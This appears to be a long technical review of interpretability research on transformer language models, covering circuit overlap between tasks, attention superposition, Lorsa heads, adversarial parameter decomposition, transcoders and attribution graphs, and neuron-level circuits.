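IOI was an exception in the opposite direction, because ablating its neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. A further experiment by Li and Subramani in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. They repeated the tests with features from sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few learned directions. Ablating the 256 features in the IOI circuit left accuracy at 100%. But when they ablated the most important features for each individual example, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, which makes the name at least 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the features shared between examples represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

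Features had the same trade-off as neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while component reuse was at least 91% on every task. Features and neurons were about equally specific, with average gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of the original accuracy. The main advantage of features was that their circuits were smaller, with an average of 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. This test covered only one model.

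Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found that neurons are also specific in much larger models. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which rely on different networks in the human brain. For each task, they used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons.

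| | Tasks in the same area | Tasks in different areas |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap of important neurons | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Average fall in accuracy when ablating another task's neurons | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The separation was clearest for language. Ablating the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other areas by less than 0.5%. Tasks in the same area tend to use similar words, which could explain some of the overlap. However, GPT-2 can represent the meanings of the words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, and it showed only the division between language and everything else. The finer divisions therefore probably depend on the ability to solve the reasoning tasks.

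These results support modularity between broad areas more than between individual tasks. Two tasks in the same area shared only 12.9% of their important neurons, yet ablating one task's neurons considerably impaired performance on the other. Han and colleagues didn't test whole heads or MLP layers, so their findings don't conflict with the low specificity of components in smaller models.

### Same components, different connections

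Two tasks can use the same components but connect them differently. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that circuits for different tasks in Gemma 3 12B shared far more components than edges. This is partly expected, because two circuits can share an edge only if they share the components at both ends.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared the edges in EAP-IG circuits for ten tasks in five models. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" were similar whether the problem used digits or words, but writing the same expression out in words, without calculating the answer, used a different circuit. The circuits for arithmetic and language were largely separate, even when both tasks involved working out which parts of an expression or sentence belong together. The edges therefore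 seem to depend more on the ability a task requires than on its vocabulary. Kisako and colleagues tested whether one task's circuit could reproduce another task, which doesn't show how much harm removing that circuit's edges would do.

The effect of one head on another can also change with the task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models the same facts about which of the points A, B and C are connected, and changed only the question. They asked either whether there is a path from A to C through B, or whether A connects directly to C. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same small change to an early head had more than twice as much effect on a later head under the question about a direct connection, a difference that a list of shared components would not show.

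### Why do component circuits overlap?

The shared set may include 14 MLP layers because MLP layers do general-purpose work that every task needs, such as retrieving knowledge or turning tokens into more useful representations. If so, editing one of these layers to change a single behaviour could affect many other behaviours. Methods such as ROME are designed to limit these side effects, but researchers would still need to test the edited model on unrelated tasks.

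Another possibility is that whole layers are too coarse a unit, because two tasks may need different neurons in the same MLP layer. Pomerants and colleagues found evidence for this in the protein models. Their circuit for approximate repeats included most MLP layers, but keeping about 3% of the neurons in each recovered most of the circuit's performance. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the neuron circuits of different tasks hardly overlapped, except for the two ARC tasks. This suggests that the shared layers don't just do the same work for every task. They may still do some general-purpose work, because both scoring methods ignore neurons that behave identically on the clean and corrupted prompts, while ablating a layer removes those neurons too.

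If layers are too coarse, an edit should target particular neurons or directions in activation space. Choosing them would still be hard, because the important neurons vary between examples. For instance, editing the neurons in the IOI circuit might not change which name the model chooses.

The overlap could also be partly an artefact of the scoring method. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP layers and had specificity gaps of about 1 point or less, while the RelP circuits had gaps of about 13 points.

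In the other three models, the RelP gaps were also close to zero, so EAP-IG's preference for MLP layers can't fully explain the lack of specificity. But RelP's component circuits did little more damage than random sets, so a large gap would be unlikely even if tasks have separate mechanisms. Before editing a component because of its score, researchers should therefore check its effect by patching it directly, preferably after comparing several scoring methods.

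The overlap may also reflect useful reuse. Heads that detect a repeated word or find the next item in a sequence could be useful in any task that needs that operation. The coloured-objects experiment is the best evidence for this, because changing the S-inhibition heads affected the name movers as expected from the IOI circuit. Overlap alone is weaker evidence, since Li and Subramani found it even between the circuits for addition and science questions. When tasks do reuse a component, fixing it could improve several of them, but removing it to suppress one behaviour could disable the others, as happened to arithmetic in Llama 2 7B.

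## Does one attention head perform one computation?

An attention head may not be a natural unit of computation, because it may perform several operations, only part of an operation that it shares with other heads, or both. A circuit drawn as a set of heads doesn't show whether a head used in two tasks performs the same operation in each, or whether several of the circuit's heads carry out one operation together.

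### Several jobs in one head

Some heads have more than one documented behaviour. In GPT-2 small, two heads that act as induction heads on repeated text mainly supply a position in the IOI circuit. Successor heads, a clearer example, raise the logit of the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "2" after "1". *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that these heads also complete acronyms, copy tokens and show greater-than behaviour. Advancing through days and through numbers could be a single operation, but it is hard to describe completing an acronym as the same one.

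A list of behaviours doesn't show whether they use separate parts of the head's weights. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for such parts by splitting heads and MLP layers into singular directions. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix M as a sum:

M = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

If M is a head's OV matrix, then Mx is what the head copies from a position with residual stream vector x. Each term in the singular value decomposition of M reads x along one direction, v, multiplies the result by σ, and writes it along another direction, u. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 nonzero terms, because each of its value vectors has only 64 entries. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions.

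Ahmad and colleagues found that heads with a single label, such as the name movers in the IOI circuit, contain several overlapping subfunctions along different singular directions. On the IOI, greater-than and gendered-pronoun tasks, the known circuit components were strongly active along only a few directions, so a circuit made of whole heads includes more than the task needs.

Some of the directions were hard to interpret, perhaps partly because of the method. If a head's computations use directions that aren't at right angles, or if it has more computations than dimensions, the singular directions will mix them. The method also splits each head separately, so it can't reveal a computation that several heads share.

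### One job in several heads

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that an attention layer performs more computations than it has heads by spreading each computation over several heads. Heads can also share a computation when the layer has enough heads for each computation to have its own. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) don't count this as superposition.

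*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes an early toy model from Anthropic that had to learn several patterns like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", which a single head's OV circuit can't distinguish. There were more such patterns than heads, so the patterns had to share heads.

Jermyn, Olah and Conerly (2024), in *Further investigation of attention superposition*, used a more general set-up. They generated five attention heads with fixed random OV weights and sparse attention patterns, and filled the residual stream with random numbers. They then trained a model with fewer heads (two, in the version He and colleagues describe) to represent the five. The result closely resembled the geometry in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where networks stored five features in two dimensions.

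According to *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the experiment shows that attention superposition is possible, and it helped persuade Anthropic to make the subject a research priority. But the researchers put the five true units into the data themselves, whereas nobody knows the true units of a language model in advance.

### Replacing 12 heads with 6,000

He and colleagues tried to find these units in Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), trains a substitute for each attention layer with 500 to 1,000 times as many heads. Each Lorsa head can move only one number between positions:

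1. It computes an attention pattern, A, from queries and keys, as an ordinary head does.
2. At each position j, it computes a single value, v_j, by reading the residual stream along one direction.
3. At the current position i, it adds up these values, weighted by attention: z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
4. The layer keeps only the heads with the largest z_i at that position. It multiplies each head's z_i by that head's output direction and adds up the results.

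Training minimises the difference between this sum and the original layer's output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 original heads in each layer, and 64 of them are active on any one token.

Many Lorsa heads are narrow versions of known heads. One does induction only for the word "you", and others do it for last names or abbreviations. In Llama 3.1, three Lorsa heads together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions. Another three identify 62 in a similar way.

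For each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M, He and colleagues estimated how much each original head contributed, then counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of the Lorsa head.

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | About 1/2 |
| Two | About 1/4 |
| Three | About 1/8 |
| More than three | About 1/8 |

In their summary, about 25% of the units are spread across multiple heads. That figure matches the share of units that need three or more heads, but including units that need two raises it to about half. Both shares also depend on the 90% cutoff, because a unit that gets 89% of its output from a single head counts as shared.

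Lorsa heads are not fully independent of one another. In Pythia-160M, each group of 64 shares one QK circuit, so a layer has only 96 separate QK circuits. He et al. acknowledge that such a group is almost identical to an ordinary head whose 64 value dimensions can switch on and off separately. However, they found that Lorsa learns something new about where to attend. Fixing its QK circuits to the original model's left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, while training them from scratch left 11.3%.

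Performance fell sharply when the Lorsa heads' QK circuits had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads. The evidence that heads consist of smaller units is therefore stronger for what heads copy than for how they choose where to attend. Most of the Lorsa heads were also inactive, and early attempts to find Lorsa heads in different layers that work together through queries or keys failed.

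### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Researchers at Anthropic kept the original heads and looked for the reasons behind each head's attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, depends linearly on the residual stream at each of the two positions. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes the vector at the query position as features f_m with activations a_m, and the vector at the key position as features g_n with activations b_n. The score is then a sum over pairs:

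score = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (f_m W_QK g_n) + terms for biases and errors

Here W_QK is the matrix of the head's QK circuit. A positive term means a feature at the current position increases attention to a feature at the earlier position, and a negative term means it reduces that attention.

They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two kinds of feature at the second "Mary" contribute to this prediction, and each interacts with a different kind of feature at the earlier "Sue".

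| Feature at the current token | Interaction with "token after Mary" | Interaction with "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Strong | Not strong |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | Not strong | Strong |

The table shows that the heads use at least two separate rules. If they used a single rule, such as attending to any name whenever a name is likely to follow, both features at the current token would interact with both features at "Sue". Kamath and colleagues saw several more rules, including a general tendency to attend to names.

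They also calculated how much of the information passing between two features travels through each head. In a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, they selected the heads that carried the most information from "Sally" to the end of the prompt, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from these heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When they prevented the other heads from changing their attention in response, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, apparently because the other heads had been compensating, as in the self-repair experiments.

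The method can also reveal two computations that interfere with each other in one head. Kamath and colleagues found that on ordinary multiple-choice questions, some heads attend to the right option because it carries "correct answer" features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examines such heads when the user first states a harmful purpose. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on 129 two-option questions then fell from 100% to 48.1%, about chance.

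The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases, but the heads no longer attended to the right option reliably. A feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative was active at the query position. In the QK circuits of these heads, this refusal feature interacted negatively with features that detect harmful phrases. In one typical head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature interacted very little with the "correct answer" features.

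Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when the researchers suppressed it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. The harm-detection features were harder to manipulate. Suppressing the one identified on the correct option didn't reliably help, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Other harm-related features may contribute, and so may parts of the activations that the learned features don't capture. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, but they suggest that a label such as "answer selection head" describes only one of the computations that determine where the head attends.

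This approach explains attention scores, but a head's attention to one token also depends on the scores of all the others, because the softmax normalizes across them. The approach also depends on how well the learned features describe the residual stream, and it does not split the head's weights into parts.

### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues divide the weights themselves, without assuming that the boundaries between heads matter. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, looks for simple parts that add up to the original weights, only a few of which are necessary on any one input. (They call the parts subcomponents.) It works as follows:

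1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, W ≈ U_1V_1ᵀ + U_2V_2ᵀ + …. Each part reads one direction, V, and writes along one direction, U. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the parts can represent computations in superposition.
2. It keeps whatever the parts fail to reproduce as a remainder, so that the total always equals the original matrix. Training shrinks the remainder, which should be unnecessary on every input.
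3. A second network estimates each part's causal importance, g, at each token. A value of 0 means that removing any amount of the part should leave the output unchanged, and 1 means that the part is necessary. A penalty keeps these values low.
4. To test the estimates, the method multiplies each part by g + (1 − g)r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength, one with g = 0.25 can fall to a quarter, and one with g = 0 can disappear.
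5. It chooses r at random in some tests. In others, it searches for the values that change the model's output most. Training then adjusts the parts and the importance estimates to keep the output close to the original in both kinds of test.
6. A further penalty discourages parts that matter on many tokens, because two unrelated jobs can sometimes fit into one rank-one part.

The worst-case search in step 5 matters when parts cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would let the method discard both. The search would find that removing just one changes the logit by 1, so both count as important.

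*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which uses an earlier version of the method, points out that importance in this sense measures how removable a part is. This isn't strictly a causal property, because the effect of an ablation depends on interactions within the model. The paper also explains why the importance network needs to see more than one token. Otherwise the network would have to give a part the same importance at both occurrences of "bank" in a sentence, even if only one affected the output.

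Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six attention heads per layer, leaving out the embedding and unembedding matrices. The method ended up using about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 were important at each token.

### A previous-token rule shared by several heads

In a transformer's code, the query matrices of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, and so do the key matrices. A single part can therefore write to the queries or keys of several heads. The attention score in head h, from position i to position j, is a sum over pairs of a query part c and a key part d:

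score = Σ_c Σ_d (x_i · V_c) (U_c,h · R U_d,h) (V_d · x_j)

Here x_i and x_j are the normalised residual stream vectors, and U_c,h is head h's section of U_c. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions, which is how this model represents word order. Only the middle factor differs between heads. Suppose the first factor is 2 and the last is 3. If the middle factor is 0.5 in one head and 0.2 in another, the same pair adds 3 to the first head's score and 1.2 to the second's.

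Head 1 in layer 1 (counting from zero) looks like a standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the token just before the current one. Several other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token, but less strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one pair, query part 316 and key part 329, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Both parts have their largest weights in head 1 but also substantial weights in other heads. In several heads, the middle factor for this pair is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

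They then tested the pair with ablations. Removing query part 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect on average. Subtracting just this pair's contribution from the scores also eliminated attention to recent tokens across these heads.

The heads seem to share a rule for where to attend but copy different information. The directions they read overlap about as much as random directions, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that several heads together may be able to read more information from the previous token than one head could, though they describe the effects as very weak.

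Head 1 also takes part in other computations. Query part 316 interacts with key part 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, and it is active in almost every head in the layer, at different ranges. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, while head 1 seems to attend to the current token when that token is a boundary. Head 1 therefore contributes to at least two computations, and it shares both with other heads.

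No query or key part in the layer had all its weight in one head, but this alone is weak evidence for shared computation, because the parts cover every head by default. The method's penalties may also contribute, since they would favour combining two heads' separate previous-token rules into one part if the rules read the same direction and were needed on every token. The ablations show that the part affects several heads, but they can't rule out that it combines rules the model learned separately.

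### Circuits made of weight parts

Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for circuits made of these parts. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They searched for the responsible parts twice, once with the worst-case test and once by just removing everything outside the circuit.

| | Worst-case test | Simple removal |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the circuit | 150 | 6 |
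| Probability of "her" with the other parts removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Probability under worst-case ablation of the other parts | 0.443 | Below 0.0005 |

Both circuits contain the same two main pathways. In one, attention in layer 3 carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost". The query and key parts it uses are active on almost every token, so this doesn't require an attention rule specific to gender. In the other pathway, MLP layers detect that "lost" is a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow.

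The six-part circuit would pass an ordinary test of faithfulness, and it even works on "The lady lost", but it leaves out the parts that suppress other predictions. The worst-case test is very severe because it finds partial ablations that would never occur in normal use. Failing it therefore doesn't show that the six parts are the wrong ones.

A second example is more direct evidence that simple removal can mislead. In "< u , v >", the model predicts the closing bracket with probability 0.547. Ablating the circuit's layer 1 attention output parts from the full model lowered this to 0.015. When the researchers ablated the same parts from the circuit, with everything outside it already removed, the probability stayed at about 1. A researcher who tested only the isolated circuit would have concluded that these parts didn't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem probably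 affects much of the earlier research on circuits.

They also edited one part in an MLP layer so that the model would complete emoticons such as ":)" as ":o", a surprised face. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere.

### How good is the decomposition?

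For MLP layers, the main alternative is a transcoder, a wider substitute layer with few active features. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, for a given number of active units, their method preserved the model's performance better than transcoders trained in the standard way, to reproduce each layer's output. This advantage disappeared when they trained both to reproduce the model's final predictions. The table shows how much the loss rose when they replaced all four MLP layers. Each replacement received either the original model's activations or activations containing errors from earlier replacements.

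| Method | Original activations | Activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Transcoders did best under the conditions they were trained for but much worse under the others, which suggests they had learned to compensate for particular errors. The weight parts had lower peak accuracy, but their accuracy varied less across conditions. The number of weight parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the researchers increased the maximum eightfold, while the number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the space available.

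The decomposition still loses much of the model's ability. Keeping only the important parts at each token raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The estimates of importance also fail under a more thorough worst-case search. The KL divergence from the original model rises from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because the search can exploit random interference from parts that normally do nothing, but they haven't settled how much is enough.

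Different training runs also find different parts. When the researchers matched each part with the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training and 1 for identical parts. They suggest that many decompositions may be equally faithful, the same non-identifiability problem that affects circuits. Another run might therefore divide the previous-token computation differently. The method has also not yet been shown to work on large models, and the detailed analysis covers only a few behaviours in a small one.

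### Why do some heads look like single units?

Olah, lead author of *Zoom In*, argued in a forum comment that most heads identified as induction heads at least primarily perform induction, even if there is some superposition. He considered previous-token heads an even clearer case, especially in larger models. He et al. found evidence for this view in Pythia-160M, where one head in layer 5 contributed more than four times as much to induction as any other head.

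Whether such a head is a single unit depends partly on the level of detail. Induction as a whole is concentrated in that dominant head, but the Lorsa head that does induction for "you" draws almost equally on it and on another head in the same layer.

He and colleagues don't explain why induction mostly occupies a single head when other computations don't. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the most important features got their own dimensions when features were often active together, and the most important computations might likewise get their own heads when many are often needed at once. But how often a computation is used can't be the whole explanation, because the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied uses its previous-token rule on nearly every token and still spreads it over several heads. The amount of information the computation has to copy may also matter, since each of those heads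 can copy only 128 numbers.

Another reason to put some jobs in separate heads is that jobs sharing a head compete for its attention. They will interfere if they require attention to different tokens at the same time, so jobs that seldom occur together can share a head more easily.

Some heads may also look simpler than they are because researchers name them after their behaviour on a few prompts. Kamath and colleagues label heads this way but don't expect the labels to cover everything the heads do on other text. Head 1's average attention pattern in the four-layer model would justify the name "previous-token head", but ablating the head would remove only part of the previous-token computation, along with some of the attention to boundaries. Other computations in the same layer are more concentrated. For example, the one that connects verbs such as "is" with an earlier "it" happens mostly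 in head 3 and slightly in head 5.

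## What are the units of computation inside an MLP layer?

Circuits for quite different tasks can include most of a model's MLP layers, so researchers have to divide a layer further to see what it contributes to one task. The architecture already divides it into neurons, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Most researchers therefore turned to features, which a second model learns from the original model's activations. In 2026, several groups argued that neurons are good units after all.

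### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the vector at one point in the model, x, and describes it with a longer list of numbers, f, most of which are zero:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are learned constants. Each number in f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training brings x̂ close to x but penalises active features, so the SAE approximates each vector using only a few directions. Researchers hope that each direction then represents one concept.

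SAE features are hard to connect into circuits. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Working out how a feature before an MLP layer affects one after it would mean following all those neurons, whose responses depend on everything else in the input. Marks and colleagues, who built some of the first circuits from SAE features, estimated these effects with gradients instead.

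Dunefsky and colleagues replace the layer itself. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts its output, using a wider layer in which few units are active. Each of its features reads the residual stream along one direction and writes along another, as a neuron does. If feature A is in an earlier layer than feature B, A's direct contribution to B's input is

a_A × (d_A · e_B)

Here a_A is A's activation, d_A is the direction A writes to, and e_B is the direction B reads from. If the dot product of d_A and e_B is 0.5 and a_A is 3, A adds 1.5 to B's input. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product comes from the weights and is the same on every prompt. Researchers call this dot product a virtual weight.

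*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo et al., 2025) compared the two methods at three sizes, from about 33,000 to 131,000 features. A "skip transcoder", which adds a linear path from the layer's input to its output, gave the best results. For a given loss of performance, its features were easier to interpret than those of sparse autoencoders.

Similar features often appear in several layers in a row, which makes circuits large and repetitive. One explanation is that consecutive MLP layers build up a single feature together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) therefore uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones.

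| Method | Reads | Reproduces | Location of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The vector at one point | The same vector | That point in the model |
| Transcoder | One MLP layer's input | That layer's output | One MLP layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | One MLP layer's input, for each feature | The outputs of that layer and later ones | One layer for reading, several for writing |

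Learned features don't always correspond to one component. A feature that an SAE finds in the residual stream may combine contributions from every earlier head and MLP layer. A transcoder feature belongs to a particular MLP layer, but usually not to a particular neuron. Features that span layers are even harder to assign to a component. *fmxcoders* examines crosscoders, which learn features from several layers jointly. The features' output weights were spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determined whether a feature was active.

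### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a circuit for a single prompt, with features as its main nodes. Ameisen and colleagues build one roughly as follows:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the features active at each token.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the cross-layer transcoder. For each layer and token they add an error node, which supplies whatever part of the MLP output the transcoder fails to reproduce. With these corrections, the replacement gives the same output as the original model on this prompt.
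3. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values. The input to each feature is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and token embeddings.
4. They use these contributions as edges and remove the nodes that have little influence on the output.
5. They group related features, interpret the graph, and check it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

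Anthropic used such graphs to study multi-step reasoning and planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Several other groups have since implemented the method for open models. They reproduced many of the original findings, according to a report on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

### What the graphs leave out

An error node makes the totals correct, but nobody can interpret it. If much of the influence on an answer passes through error nodes, the graph leaves that much of the computation unexplained.

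The errors can be large. In a 2024 forum comment, Lucius Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made it as bad at predicting text as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. A circuit needs SAEs at several layers, which could make this worse. Bushnaq thought many people outside the field didn't realise how large the errors were, perhaps partly because almost all SAE papers reported the loss on a linear scale, where the rise looks small. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the transcoder paper, replied that SAEs might still be useful despite their errors.

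Features can also be less natural than they look. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides a concept among several narrower features, so the number of nodes in a circuit depends partly on the size of the dictionary. In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one in some of the cases the general one should cover. For example, a feature for cities might be inactive on "Paris" because a separate "Paris" feature already encodes that Paris is a city. A graph for a prompt about Paris would then omit the general feature, even if the model uses the same mechanism for all cities.

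Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also can't show why a head attended to a token, only that it brought information from that token to another. For a task like induction, why the head attended there is most of what we want to know. Kamath and colleagues developed a method that provides part of the answer by explaining attention scores with pairs of features.

A transcoder can also match an MLP layer's outputs through a different mechanism, because training rewards it only for matching the outputs with few active features. Anthropic's interpretability team demonstrated this in 2025 in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, using layers that compute absolute values. Two neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the team could still construct cases in which the transcoder's mechanism differed from the layer's.

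### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, posted in February 2026, identifies a more specific bias. If a model computes B from A and then C from B, a cross-layer transcoder may represent both B and C as computed directly from A. The graph would then omit B's influence on C.

The researchers demonstrated this on a network whose weights they had set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with inputs of +1 for true and −1 for false. Its first layer has four neurons:

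e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The other two neurons, g and h, do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without ever activating a feature in the second layer. It used eight features in the first layer as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. In the actual network, the second layer's neuron computes the answer from the results of the four neurons in the first layer. When the researchers trained an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the second layer's transcoder used only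 those intermediate results, as the network does.

The bias comes from how training measures sparsity. Once a feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little or nothing to the sparsity penalty, whereas activating another feature in a later layer adds a separate penalty. Some versions penalise the size of a feature's output weights, but they join the weights for all layers into one vector and penalise its length. If a feature writes to four layers with a strength of 1 each, the penalty is √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write to one layer with a strength of 1 would have a total penalty of 4.

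In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the predicted token came from features in the first two layers when the graphs used cross-layer transcoders. With ordinary transcoders, the contribution was spread fairly evenly over all layers.

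Graphs built with ordinary transcoders and with cross-layer transcoders could lead to different conclusions about the model. For example, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" almost with certainty in the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the ordinary transcoders' graph, a general group of features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features favouring forms of "sell". In the cross-layer graph, the prediction came almost directly from the individual words, as if the model had memorised the text.

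The verb features also responded to text outside the licence, activating on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. This is good evidence that the model has a general mechanism that is missing from the cross-layer graph. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the model's true circuit for the licence, and that some of the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the ordinary transcoders.

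One commenter on the post wanted a test on inputs other than +1 and −1, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers replied that two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods, so matching outputs don't show that the steps are the same. Which view is right depends on what the graph is for, and someone who wants to know whether a model reasons through a problem or recalls the answer needs the steps. Another commenter thought the licence example might show only that this transcoder had missed a feature.

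The researchers thought the most promising remedy was to penalise the output weights for each layer separately, so that writing to four layers would incur a penalty of 4. A third commenter had already tried this to some extent with Qwen3 models and saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. Researchers could also let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, limiting each feature to five layers would reduce the number of output matrices from 3,240 to about 400, though a feature could still skip steps within those five.

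The replications on Neuronpedia don't rule out an error, because another transcoder trained with the same incentive could reproduce it. A better test is to block the connection between two layers in the original model. The behaviour should persist if both layers were only strengthening one feature, but stop if the second layer uses a result from the first.

### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons avoid many of these problems because they are part of the model and leave no error term. Researchers had rejected them partly because circuits made of neurons seemed to need far more nodes than circuits made of features. Arora and colleagues found that the apparent difference in size was largely due to an unfair comparison.

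Earlier studies compared SAE features with the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead used the layer's neurons, which are the activations before its last matrix (the down-projection), and found circuits of the same quality that were about 100 times smaller than those built from the outputs.

They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages computations to align with single neurons during training. The individual numbers in the output vector aren't special in this way. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the surrounding matrices to compensate would change every number in the vector but leave the model's behavior the same.

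They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences with four structures, some of which included a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each structure, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, they were about the same size, and about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

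This was a narrow task with very regular sentences, and neurons only matched SAE features. However, Arora and colleagues report further evidence for their conclusions from two Gemma 2 models with a different set of SAEs. They also found small groups of neurons for the steps in a harder task, where the model has to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Changing the activity of these groups changed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier studied the same task with cross-layer transcoders, and the neurons gave similar results without any extra training.

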